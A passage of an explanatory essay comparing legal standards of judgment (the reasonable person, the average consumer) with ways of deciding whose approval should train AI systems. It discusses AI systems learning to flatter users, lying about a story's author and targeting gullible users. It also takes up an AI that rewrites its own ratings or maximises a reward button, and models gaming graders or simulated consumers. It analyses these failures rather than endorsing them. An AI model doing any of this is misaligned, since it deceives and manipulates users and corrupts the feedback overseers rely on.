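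Richard Posner, who wrote the opinion, justified the difference by asking what the two sides would have agreed to if they had foreseen the dispute. Nobody selling pig iron to a steel plant would let the plant's manager reject it for being ugly, but someone who commissions a portrait wants one that pleases him, not "a jury of connoisseurs". A supplier will also charge more if the buyer can reject the work on a whim, and General Motors had no obvious reason to pay extra for that right when buying an unpainted factory wall.

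On this reasoning, whether the work is a wall or a portrait is only evidence of whose reaction the parties wanted to count. The court added that General Motors could have rejected the walls even unreasonably if it had really bargained for the right to apply its representative's private taste.

The choice of standard doesn't depend only on whether a contract concerns art or business. In the California Supreme Court's *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer had agreed to buy land beside his planned shopping centre on condition that he first obtained leases "satisfactory" to him. The leases were commercial, but the court thought that a reasonable person couldn't determine whether they were satisfactory, because too much depended on their length, the rents, the tenants' finances and the kinds of shop. It therefore applied the standard used for matters of taste, which was the developer's own honest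 judgment.

So courts seem to use the reasonable person where they expect sensible people to agree, and the actual buyer where they don't. A story Ann commissions for herself is clearly like the portrait. A story an airline buys for its magazine is commercial, but sensible editors disagree about stories at least as much as developers disagree about leases.

### Feigned dissatisfaction

The landowner in *Mattei* tried to get out of the sale by arguing that the developer hadn't really promised anything, since he could always escape by claiming to dislike the leases. The court rejected this argument. It quoted an earlier Restatement, which required a buyer's dissatisfaction to be genuine and to concern "the performance, as a performance of the contract", so a buyer can't back out merely because he regrets the deal.

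Buyers usually regret a contract because prices have fallen. Casebriefsco's *Neumiller, Farms, Inc. v. Cornett* summarizes a 1979 Alabama case in which a buyer had agreed to take twelve loads of potatoes for making crisps, at $4.25 per hundredweight, if they were "to buyer satisfaction". He accepted three loads, but after the market price fell to $2.00, he began claiming the potatoes were unsatisfactory. Each load held 430 hundredweight, so rejecting one and buying a replacement at the new price would save him $967.50. According to Lexplug's *Neumiller Farms, Inc. v. Cornett*, the jury awarded the sellers $17,500, and the state's Supreme Court held that a claim of dissatisfaction made in bad faith is a breach of contract.

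The rule has two parts. The first requires a real reaction, and the potato buyer only pretended to have one, so there was nothing to defer to. The second would also exclude a real reaction with an irrelevant cause. Suppose a customer quarrels with a portrait painter over parking and then sincerely can't stand the portrait. He isn't lying, but he is displeased with the painter. This is close to the two-role test for reasons of the right kind. Courts can rarely observe a customer's reaction or its cause directly, so they rely on outside evidence such as a fall in the market price.

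The cases on satisfaction clauses mostly concern buyers who hold back approval they ought to give, because a seller who has won approval improperly has no reason to sue. Other contract rules deal with some of those sellers. A buyer can usually undo an agreement that the seller obtained by lying about something important. Under section 16 of the Restatement, the same goes for a buyer who was too drunk to understand the deal or act reasonably, if the seller had reason to know it. There is no similar rule about compliments, so a customer who bought a painting because the dealer praised her eye for colour generally has to keep it.

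### The haystack

Menlove, an English farmer, built a haystack near the edge of his land, close to two cottages owned by his neighbour Vaughan. For five weeks people warned him that it might catch fire. His stock was insured, and he said he "would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the stack, which may have made matters worse. The hay heated until it caught fire, and the fire spread through his barn and stables to the cottages, which it destroyed.

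In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the jury had to compare Menlove with a prudent man, and it found against him. His lawyers asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have considered only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he shouldn't have to pay for the misfortune of not being very intelligent. Chief Justice Tindal of the Court of Common Pleas answered that people's judgment varies as much as the length of their feet, so a standard based on each person's own judgment would be no rule at all. Everyone had to take the care that "a man of ordinary prudence" would take.

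Forty years later, the court let Cranage's honest reaction decide his case, as Menlove's lawyers had asked for their client. But Gibson had agreed to depend on Cranage's reaction and risked only his own fee, while Vaughan lost two cottages without ever agreeing to rely on Menlove's judgment. The people a chatbot's safety restrictions protect haven't agreed to rely on each user's judgment either.

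Like "normal", Tindal's phrase "ordinary prudence" can be read statistically, as the care people usually take, or normatively, as the care they should take. Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, survey the theories that lawyers have built on each reading. One theory popular with economists is the Hand formula, named after an American judge. Under this formula, a person is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of an injury multiplied by the size of the loss. Vaughan's lawyers valued the cottages at £500. If we assume, for illustration, that the chance of fire was 10%, the expected loss was £50, and Menlove should have taken the stack down if that cost him less than £50.

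Ordinary people don't seem to reason like this. In four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that people's judgments of reasonable behavior consistently depended on what others do, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost. Courts have been warier of custom. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, about tugboats that lacked working radios, the court said that reasonable care is usually common care, but that a whole trade can fall behind. If that applied to chatbots, a company couldn't defend a chatbot that flatters users just by showing that its competitors' chatbots do the same.

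### Between the average and the ideal

*How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) tests whether people's idea of the reasonable follows the average or the ideal. Some participants estimated the average amount of something, others the ideal amount and others the reasonable amount. For the delay before a criminal trial, the mean answers were 17 weeks for the average, 7 for the ideal and 10 for the legally reasonable. For the time a shop should accept returns, they were 4, 6 and 5 weeks.

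Most of his other questions gave the same pattern.

| What people estimated | Number of quantities | Quantities where "reasonable" fell between average and ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable everyday amounts, such as hours of television | 20 | 17 |
| Legally reasonable amounts of the same things | 20 | 18 |
| Reasonable amounts in legal disputes, such as loan interest | 13 | 11 |
| Legally reasonable amounts in the same disputes | 13 | 11 |

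If "reasonable" figures had been equally likely to fall above, below or between the average and ideal figures, they would have fallen between them for only about a third of the quantities. Tobia concludes that the reasonable is a hybrid of what is common and what is good. The reasonable figures nearly always fell on the side of the ideal nearer the average. They should have fallen on both sides if people were ignoring the average and compromising between competing ideals, a possibility Tobia also considered.

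The evidence is a little weaker than the table suggests. In the third row, people's estimates of the ideal predicted the reasonable amount almost as well alone as together with the average. The results are also group means, so they don't show that any individual blended the average and the ideal. If 30% of people had given the average delay of 17 weeks and 70% the ideal of 7, the mean would have been exactly 10. People would then disagree about what "reasonable" means rather than share a hybrid concept.

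Tobia and colleagues later repeated the approach with 2,351 people in ten countries, including Brazil, India, Lithuania and the United States, and found a common core across languages and legal systems. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) argues that the studies together count against both the cost-benefit view and a demanding moral standard. Baumgartner and Kneer challenge the original finding. They used machine learning to classify how laypeople use the word "reasonable", and found that in most cases people use it to evaluate something, not to describe what is usual.

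Kneer (2022), in *Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus*, found in three studies that people's judgments of whether conduct was reasonable depended on its outcome. The legal standard is generally what a reasonable person would have done before the outcome was known. Jurors who learn that the haystack burned may therefore hold its builder to a higher standard than they would if it had only smouldered.

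The reasonable person standard depends partly on how jurors picture that person. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg gave people eleven invented cases, including one in which a woman shoots her abusive husband while he is attacking her. Each case listed fifteen facts about the defendant's demographics, personality and actions. When participants imagined a reasonable person in the defendant's situation, they kept 59% of these facts the same. A separate group, asked which facts would be different, chose 6%, and 95% of those were actions. People kept the features that seemed normal and changed the ones that seemed abnormal and within the defendant's control.

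The reasonable person in these experiments is therefore the defendant with some corrections, rather than a stranger with average traits. In this way she resembles Railton's better-informed self. But the corrections depend on what seems normal. If chatbots flattered everybody and most people fell for it, jurors who built a reasonable user this way would probably leave her just as easy to flatter.

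### Community standards and literary value

Obscenity law gives different judges different parts of one decision. Under the US Supreme Court's *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if it meets three conditions:

1. The average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to prurient interest, roughly a shameful interest in sex.
2. It depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way.
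3. Taken as a whole, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Local standards govern the first two conditions for obscenity, so the same magazine can be obscene in one state and legal in another. That seems acceptable for offensiveness, because a thing that offends nobody in a place isn't offensive there. A case from Rockford, Illinois, raised the question of whether local standards should also govern the third condition, which concerns value. Police had bought magazines from Pope, an attendant at an adult bookshop, and the trial court told the jury to judge the magazines' value by the standards of the state as a whole.

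In *Pope v. Illinois* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a work's value doesn't vary from place to place with the number of people who like it, so the right test is whether a reasonable person would find serious value in it. The vote was five to four, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Digging Into Obscenity Again* (1987). In a footnote, the Court added that a work can pass this test even if only a minority of the population sees any value in it.

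Using the reasonable person to settle the value of literature is hard to reconcile with the satisfaction cases, where a portrait was the standard example of something a reasonable person can't settle. But Cranage's clause concerned whether one man was pleased, while *Pope* concerned whether a book has any serious value, a much easier test to meet and one on which sensible people may agree. The *Pope* majority also had a practical purpose, since a constitutional right to publish unpopular work would be worth little if most people in a community could remove it by disliking the work.

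Justice Scalia agreed with the result but thought it impossible to assess literary or artistic value objectively. He suggested that the reasonable man was little help with art, and that courts would have to replace him with something like a "man of tolerably good taste". This is nearly Hume's critic, though with less refined taste, and Scalia thought the description showed that there was no ascertainable standard. CBLDF's *Obscenity Case Files* (2013), published by a fund that defends the free speech of comic book creators and sellers, makes the related complaint that jurors still use their own taste when they imagine what a reasonable person would value.

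Justice Stevens, in dissent, proposed to protect any work in which *some* reasonable people could find serious value. His test resembles the rule that a joke is funny if at least one comedic saint would laugh. That rule is too generous for jokes, but a similar rule suits obscenity law better, because a wrongful conviction does more harm than leaving a worthless magazine on sale.

### The average consumer

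European courts developed their own imaginary judge, the average consumer, in cases about packaging and advertising. A German firm, Gut Springenheide, sold eggs under the name "6-Korn" (six-grain) and put a slip in each box that praised the effect of the hens' feed on the eggs. The six grains made up only 60% of the feed. Hearing the case, Germany's highest administrative court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether "misleading" depends on what actual buyers expect or on an objective idea of the buyer that courts can apply without asking anyone.

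In 1998 the Court of Justice told national courts to consider the presumed expectations of "an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". A national court that found it especially hard to judge whether consumers would be misled could order a survey, and could decide under its own law what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban.

The average consumer, as described, resembles Tindal's prudent man more than a statistical average. Much also depends on how observant "reasonably observant" is. In a 2000 case about strawberry jam sold as naturally pure, the Court of Justice assumed that consumers who care about ingredients read the list on the label. In 2015 it considered a fruit tea whose box showed raspberries and vanilla flowers, though the tea contained neither. The ingredients list was accurate, but the Court held that an accurate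 list may not be enough to correct a false impression the average consumer gets from the rest of the box.

Directive 2005/29/EC, the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices, adopted the average consumer as its benchmark. Its preamble states that the test "is not a statistical test" and leaves courts to work out the typical reaction for themselves. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to make the average consumer make a purchasing decision she wouldn't otherwise have made.

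A trader could exploit this standard by misleading only the few people who are easy to mislead. Article 5(3) therefore makes an exception when a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the trader could reasonably foresee this. The benchmark then becomes the average member of that group. For example, the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to pick out the users who rewarded bad advice, so it would pass a test based on the average user but fail one based on the average gullible user. The exception might not cover the chatbot, though, because the directive applies only to commercial practices, and because "clearly identifiable" may mean identifiable to a person, not to a model that has detected a pattern.

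### Consumers with biases

If the average consumer is careful and well-informed, it isn't obvious that a sales trick can fool her. Italy's Council of State put a version of this problem to the Court of Justice in a case about the bank Compass Banca. The bank had offered customers personal loans together with unrelated insurance, and they signed both at the same time. Italy's competition authority thought that presenting the two together could make people believe they needed the insurance to get the loan, and it fined the bank €4.7 million. The Council of State asked whether the law should drop the classical picture of a rational consumer in favour of one based on research into bounded rationality, which studies how people decide with limited attention and predictable biases.

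In *Compass Banca* (C-646/22), decided in November 2024, the Court kept the standard of the reasonably well-informed and circumspect consumer, but held that it doesn't rule out cognitive biases impairing that consumer's decisions. It also held that offering the two contracts together isn't always aggressive or unfair. An authority still has to show that the practice was likely to distort the average consumer's behaviour in the actual circumstances.

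The more biases the average consumer is assumed to have, the more sales practices the directive forbids. By contrast, a theory that treats flattered readers as normal has to accept flattering stories as good. The difference is that the directive compares the consumer's choice after meeting a practice with the choice she would have made without it. The practice is unfair if it is likely to impair her decision and so change what she chooses. Her biases help explain how the practice works, but they don't make her purchase a good guide to what she wants.

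Some legal scholars, including Natali Helberger and Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, argue that nearly everybody is vulnerable online, because sellers can adjust what they show each person and test which version works. They think the law should therefore stop treating vulnerability as a feature of a few groups. The European Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act since it reviewed consumer law in 2024. It consulted the public in 2025, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026.

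The planned act isn't in force, so it hasn't changed the standard, and it isn't clear that it would. The Commission's plans have centred on particular practices, such as manipulative interface designs, addictive features and personalized offers that exploit people's weaknesses. The existing directive already has an annex of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, such as falsely claiming that an offer will end very soon. A court that applies the annex doesn't need to ask how anyone would react, so adding items would reduce how often courts need the average consumer standard without changing it. Like any fixed list of bad conditions, though, the annex wouldn't cover tricks that nobody has thought of yet.

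### Exaggeration that nobody believes

American regulators were once stricter. In 1944 a federal court upheld an order against the makers of a "rejuvenescence" face cream, reasoning that the law protects even the ignorant and credulous. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, set a narrower test in its 1983 policy statement on deception. Under this test, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. When an advertiser targets a group such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.

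The reasonable consumer doesn't have to be typical. Under the FTC's policy, an advertisement can be deceptive even if most people understand it correctly, as long as it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. But some mistakes are too foolish to count, such as the FTC's example of believing that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

The policy also allows puffery, exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The EU's directive likewise allows advertising claims that aren't meant to be taken literally. "The most gripping story you'll read this year" is puffery, but "by the winner of the Booker Prize" is a factual claim, so a seller who invents it is lying.

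The law presumably tolerates puffery because a claim nobody believes can't change anyone's decision. Fogg and Nass's result casts some doubt on this, since compliments still worked on people who knew they were empty. Their experiment tested praise of the user, not boasts about a product, but if boasts have a similar effect, an advertisement could influence consumers who don't believe it, without their realizing it. Flattery escapes the usual test for a different reason. "You have a rare ear for prose" isn't a claim about the story, so it's hard to say what false belief about the product it gives anyone.

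### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act deals with manipulation directly. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, prohibits an AI system when all of the following are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. It has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
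3. It thereby causes them to take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Much of the second and third conditions comes from the 2005 directive, including the comparison with what the person would otherwise have done. The fourth, significant harm, is new, and it excludes most of the manipulation in this subject. Readers who rate a story 8 instead of 6 because it flatters them suffer no significant harm, so the system that wrote it hasn't broken this rule. The therapy chatbot that encourages a vulnerable user to take drugs could well have broken it.

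In February 2025, the Commission published non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the prohibition. In one example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Quitting may cause discomfort and stress, but the Commission doesn't count this as significant harm, so the chatbot is allowed. This resembles the case of Bob and the exercise coach, in which most people side with the later Bob. The Commission can reach the same verdict because it has a view about which outcome is healthier, and Carroll and colleagues' scores included no such view.

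In the guidelines, the Commission also notes that a system nobody designed to manipulate may pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or because such techniques can game reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer therefore can't rely on not having intended the result. This is a sensible reading of "or the effect", but it is in tension with "purposefully" in the first condition, and courts have not yet settled how to read the two together.

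Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again where this is likely to cause significant harm. Unlike the 2005 list, this one omits credulity, so a merely gullible user would have to rely on the general ban.

### Asking consumers, or simulating them

Courts and regulators sometimes check their guesses with a survey. Typically, half the respondents see the disputed packaging and the other half see a control version without the disputed claim. Suppose 28% of people who see the six-grain egg box believe the hens ate only those six grains, and 12% of people who see a plain box believe the same. The claim then accounts for about 16 percentage points. Without the control group, the full 28% would seem to be the label's effect, including what people already assumed about hens.

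Whether 16 points is too many depends on the legal standard. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, an American appeals court thought it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advertisement misled 15%, or even 10%, of the public. An EU court applying the 2005 directive has no such threshold, because the average consumer test isn't statistical. The court could learn that 40% of shoppers misread a label and still decide that a reasonably observant person would have read it correctly. Survey answers can also fail to reflect any existing opinion, since many shoppers have never thought about what hens eat.

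Surveys are slow and expensive, and a small business in a lawsuit often can't afford one. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes using language models instead. He gave models versions of published experiments about negligence, consent and contracts, and reports that they reproduced several patterns in laypeople's answers. On negligence, for instance, the models' judgments depended more on what others do than on whether a precaution was worth its cost, as the judgments of Jaeger's participants had. He argues that courts could use simulated people to check their intuitions, that poorer litigants could get feedback from a simulated jury, and that regulators could test whether the public would understand a notice. A court could still depart from the lay view, but it would have to admit that it was doing so.

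Arbel simulates people's judgments of what is reasonable, not their average behaviour, so he doesn't confuse the reasonable person with the typical one. It is harder to know how far to trust the simulation where nobody has run the human version. The models' training data may have included accounts of the published experiments, which would make reproducing those results easier than predicting new ones. Models can also share human biases, such as the preference for literary passages labelled as human-written.

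A simulated consumer is also much easier to manipulate than a survey. A company that knows which model a regulator uses could rewrite its sales pitch thousands of times until the model's answers no longer show confusion, much as training against a reward model produces answers that score well without being good. Real shoppers might find the final version just as misleading as the first. A regulator could guard against this by keeping its model secret or by checking a sample of the results with people.

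## When influencing the judge counts as success

A company that rewrites its sales pitch until a simulated shopper stops misreading it may have clarified the pitch or only fooled the simulation. Which of these happened depends on whose reaction should count. The same problem arises for the story-writing system, whose operator wants readers' scores to rise from 6 to 8. The table lists five ways this could happen and shows whether the stories would count as better under each standard. A question mark means the verdict is doubtful.

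| Route | Actual users | Normal conditions | Experienced critics | Informed self | Ideal observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a better story | Better: they enjoy it more | Better: the gain comes from the words | Better (?): critics may dislike what readers like | Better: no false belief is involved | Better (?): surprises don't work on it |
| Lie about the author | Better: they enjoy it more | Not better: readers who learn the truth disagree | Not better: they judge the text | Not better: she knows who wrote it | Not better: it knows too |
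| Flatter the reader | Better: they enjoy it more | Not better (?): nothing exposes praise that reaches everyone | Not better: they have no bias in their own favour | Better (?): she may know the praise is empty and still enjoy it | Not better: it has no self-love |
| Serve drinks first | Better: they enjoy it more | Not better (?): drink may be normal for a story performed in a bar | Not better: they need a calm mind | Not better (?): the theory must also require her to be calm | Not better: its reactions never vary |
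| Reshape taste over months | Better: they enjoy it more | Better (?): afterwards readers are sober and consistent | Not better: they have read widely | Better (?): she starts from the reshaped taste | Not better (?): reshaping everyone might change what a normal human is |

Only the lie clearly fails all four of the stricter standards. Showing that it fails the normal-conditions standard takes slightly more argument, because Pettit counts missing information as a limiting factor, and normal conditions need not exclude limiting factors. But the false name distorts the reaction, and readers who learn the truth rarely go back to believing the lie, so discounting the lie leads to more agreement in the long run.

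It is unclear how a judge's informed self would view flattery, drinks or reshaping, because none of these needs a false belief that information could correct. Hume's critics reject all four kinds of manipulation, but only because they are defined that way. A developer has to hire real experts, who can be fooled, as Bredius was when he praised a forged Vermeer.

The critics and the ideal observer may also give no credit for an honest improvement, such as a plot twist that readers love but that the observer foresaw and a critic has seen many times.

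### Two stories and a compliment

The numbers in this example are invented. The system sends story A to 1,000 readers, and 55% enjoy it. It sends story B to another 1,000 with a note praising the readers' ear for prose, and 62% enjoy it. It sends B to a third group of 1,000 without the note, and 45% enjoy it.

If actual users decide, B is better, by 62% to 55%. If normal conditions exclude compliments, A is better, by 55% to 45%. The informed self's verdict is harder to predict because it depends on how much of the note's 17-point effect would remain if readers learned that everybody gets the same compliment. B stays ahead only if more than ten of those points remain. Fogg and Nass found that people responded to praise they knew was empty, so B might well stay ahead. The percentages don't show what critics or an ideal observer would prefer.

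An ordinary A/B test would compare A with the flattering version of B. With groups of this size, the seven-point gap is about three standard errors, so the developer would get a statistically significant result favouring the story that fewer people enjoy on its own.

Now suppose that a developer trains the system on these raw ratings, and that the note adds 17 points to either story. At first, the system picks A half the time and, independently, includes the note half the time. The share of readers who enjoy what they get is

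45% + ½ × 10% + ½ × 17% = 58.5%

Choosing A instead of B adds 10 points to approval, and including the note adds 17. Training strengthens whatever raises approval, so at the start it pushes towards the note 1.7 times as hard as towards the better story. If training continues long enough, the system will always send A with the note, and 72% of readers will enjoy it. Approval will have risen by 13.5 points, 8.5 from flattery and 5 from choosing the better story.

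Training on the raw ratings does teach the system something about stories, since it ends up favoring A. But a system that could only write stories like B would also show a gain, from 53.5% to 62%, without writing any better. The developer could prevent this by removing the note before anyone rates the stories, so that only the ten-point difference would affect training. Removing the compliment is much harder when it is part of the plot, as in the detective story that lets its reader guess the murderer a page early.

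### Approval becomes evidence again

If we idealize the judge, so that a story is good because readers *would* enjoy it without being complimented, then no particular reader's approval makes it good. Her rating is only evidence of how readers would react in those conditions, and it can be misleading, just as a careless proofreader's verdict on a page can be.

On this view, the correct figure for B is 45%, and the 62% is 17 points too high. The system has caused a measurement error, as someone would by holding a match under a thermometer. If actual approval is the standard instead, 62% is the correct figure, so the note has made B 17 points better and the system has succeeded.

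A developer who treats ratings as evidence has to ask how each one came about. The developer can estimate the note's 17-point effect by withholding the note from some readers at random. Other idealized reactions are much harder to estimate. For example, nobody can remove a reader's ignorance of a satire's references for an afternoon and then restore it.

Ratings can also stop being good evidence once a system trains on them. Before the system starts to write notes, readers rate A above B, as they would in normal conditions. After training has rewarded the notes, the same readers, with the same tastes, put the flattering version of B first. A developer who found before training that the ratings matched careful, unflattered judgments would therefore have to check them again afterwards.

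Calling the note a source of error doesn't show that the judge should be idealized. Someone who thinks actual approval is the standard will reply that they never cared about the 45%, and Enoch's demand for a reason to idealize still applies.

Even the actual-user standard can treat tampering with the record of people's reactions as a failure, because it counts the reactions themselves. Suppose the system breaks into the database and changes 450 thumbs-up to 620. Nobody enjoys the story more than before, so the story hasn't improved by any standard. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gives an extreme version. An AI has the fixed goal of a "reward button", which users press when the AI pleases them. It may go on to fill the solar system with ever larger numbers representing its total reward.

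### When the system wrongs its judge

Whether a story is good is a separate question from whether the system has wronged its reader. Suppose the system writes a story that Ann would rate 9 in any conditions and, to get her to open it, tells her that a famous novelist wrote it. The lie doesn't make the story worse, but Ann can still object that she decided how to spend her evening based on a false claim.

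Influence can make people enjoy a poor story without wronging them. If a host openly serves wine and then reads a dull story aloud, the guests may enjoy it. They knew what they were drinking, so the host hasn't wronged them, but the story is still dull by most standards. Manipulation can also wrong someone without changing their rating. If Ann ignores an insincere compliment and gives the story the 6 she would have given it anyway, her rating is accurate, but the system that gave the compliment has still treated her badly.

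Yudkowsky's main example shows that there are many ways to get somebody what he wants. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this could advise Fred to ask for B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him B, burn box A with a flamethrower, or secretly move the diamond into A. Most of these get Fred the diamond, but only the first two let him make an informed choice. If somebody secretly moves the diamond, Fred gets what he wanted but still believes that he guessed right.

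The wrong in manipulation seems to lie in how the manipulator gets the reaction. A lie takes away information that Ann needs to decide for herself, and someone who praises her insincerely uses her wish to write well to get a rating out of her. The person may even be glad afterwards. Suppose an exercise coach falsely tells Bob that a test shows heart trouble, and Bob takes up running and comes to love it. Bob may forgive the coach, but forgiving him implies that the lie was wrong.

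The two complaints also need different remedies. A developer can correct the measurement by dropping flattered ratings from the training data, but this doesn't help customers if the system keeps flattering them. Telling every reader about the note would deal with the deception, but it might not correct the ratings, since warning labels didn't reduce a sycophantic chatbot's influence.

Separating the complaints makes the actual-user standard easier to defend, because its supporters can still object to some ways of winning users' approval. They could say that OpenAI treated users badly with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, even if users liked the answers. But if users preferred those answers, supporters would also have to say that OpenAI replaced a better model with a worse one when it withdrew the update.

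Overriding people in the name of their better-informed selves can also wrong them. Yudkowsky distinguishes Fred's decision from his *volition*, which is what Fred would choose if he knew more. He thinks a friend shouldn't guess at this volition beyond the point where Fred would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend should accept his decision, because people are unreliable at such guesses and too inclined to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". But Yudkowsky thinks deference isn't always kind. He imagines a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous, then grants it anyway after Fred angrily orders it to stop arguing. He sees little moral difference between killing Fred this way and shooting him.

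### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's essay proposes that a future AI system far more capable than people should act on what humankind would wish if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had "grown up farther together". The system should act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky offered this as a starting point from which the system would find out what people really wanted, and he warned that he might abandon the idea within a year.

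Yudkowsky's judge is therefore an improved version of everyone. Knowing more would correct for the lie about the author, but correcting for flattery requires the clause about the people we wish we were. In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts other people. The system examines Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. It concludes that killing Steve isn't part of Fred's volition. Similarly, if Ann wishes that compliments didn't affect her judgment, the system should leave out the two points that a compliment adds. If she is happy to be swayed by compliments, the system has less reason to leave those points out.

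The proposal also counts only desires that a person would want counted. Ann might want to exclude whatever she enjoys only when drunk, as well as tastes that a system had cultivated in her. Since the proposal includes examining how Fred's desire arose, a similar examination could presumably show how her tastes did. But if the system asks her after her taste has changed, she may want the new taste to count.

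Yudkowsky designed the proposal to choose a few universal background rules, not to judge short stories. He thought humankind's volition should leave the details of people's lives alone. Under the proposal, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than making something happen.

Checking whether a system had got people's volition right would be hard. As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody has a display on the back of their neck that shows it. A system might claim to extrapolate Fred's volition and really be picturing him as a potted plant and decoding the waving of his leaves. The essay has three terms for what can go wrong:

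- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when nobody can tell whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't.
- *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred. At a short distance he would readily agree, at a medium distance he would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance he would find the result incomprehensible.

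A system that found too much spread or muddle would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that it failed "visibly and safely". This safeguard doesn't protect people from a system that is confident but wrong. Short-distance claims are easier to check because someone can explain the result to Fred and see whether he agrees, much like a disclosure test. At a long distance, Fred would be expected to disagree even if the system were right, so asking him would reveal very little.

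### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced its reorganization around a set of core values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), these are faithfulness to human intent (the foundation), harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

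A model that is faithful to intent does what Yudkowsky's helpful friend does for Fred. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* explains that a model must understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, rather than only follow their instructions literally. The judge is therefore the actual user, but her aims count for more than her approval. If Ann asks for comments on her drafts because she wants to get published, praise that leads her to send out weak ones fails her, however much she enjoys it. The user shares authority with OpenAI, which sets the boundaries, and with developers, who direct their own applications within them.

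Honesty requires a model to be truthful about what it knows and does, which should rule out passing off its own story as a novelist's. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and both flattery and slow reshaping seem to weaken that ability. An earlier revision, from October 2025, dealt with part of the reshaping problem more directly by adding a section that discourages language that could make people isolated or emotionally reliant on the model (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so this guidance probably survives in some form.

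The new version also has a subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Using this context could make it harder to notice when a system slowly reshapes someone's preferences. If Ann has asked for the same kind of story for six months, her history will suggest that she prefers it, even if the system created the preference.

OpenAI tests compliance with its Model Spec without relying on users' reactions. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 test prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec as of March 2026, each with a short rubric for judging compliance. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, reads the Spec, the conversation and the rubric, and scores the answer from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7. People also labelled sample answers so that the researchers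 could check the rubrics against human verdicts.

In one test, a developer has told a chatbot to always reply with a single haiku, and a user asks it for three romantic haiku to choose from. The compliant answer is one haiku, though the user would presumably have preferred three. The chatbot can't raise its score by charming the user, because the user doesn't rate the reply.

GPT-4o passed 72% of the tests, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the tests aren't weighted by importance or by how often such requests come up. The tests have fewer than three prompts for each part of the Spec, and these are simple everyday requests, not attempts to trick the model. The conversations are too short to reveal a chatbot that changes its user's tastes over months, though Guo and Wolfe plan to add longer ones. The grader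 is itself a judge, so a developer who trained a model to raise its scores from the grader would give the model an incentive to influence the grader instead of the user.

The Spec's examples may not help much with hard cases either. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach a model how to make difficult choices. Deciding how much praise a fairly good draft deserves is one such choice.

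OpenAI has admitted that its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated Spec, CNA reports. On the day the updated Spec came out, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to give shorter and less flattering answers, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. The change applied to signed-out users and people on free and Go plans, and did not affect the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers.

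### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic published a document of the same kind, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that they don't want Claude to be sycophantic, or to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their genuine interest. They accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code, for example, may have no wish to learn to write it and can reasonably let Claude do it. But if Ann has said she wants to become a better writer, a chatbot that quietly rewrites all her drafts may fail this test even though she loves the results.

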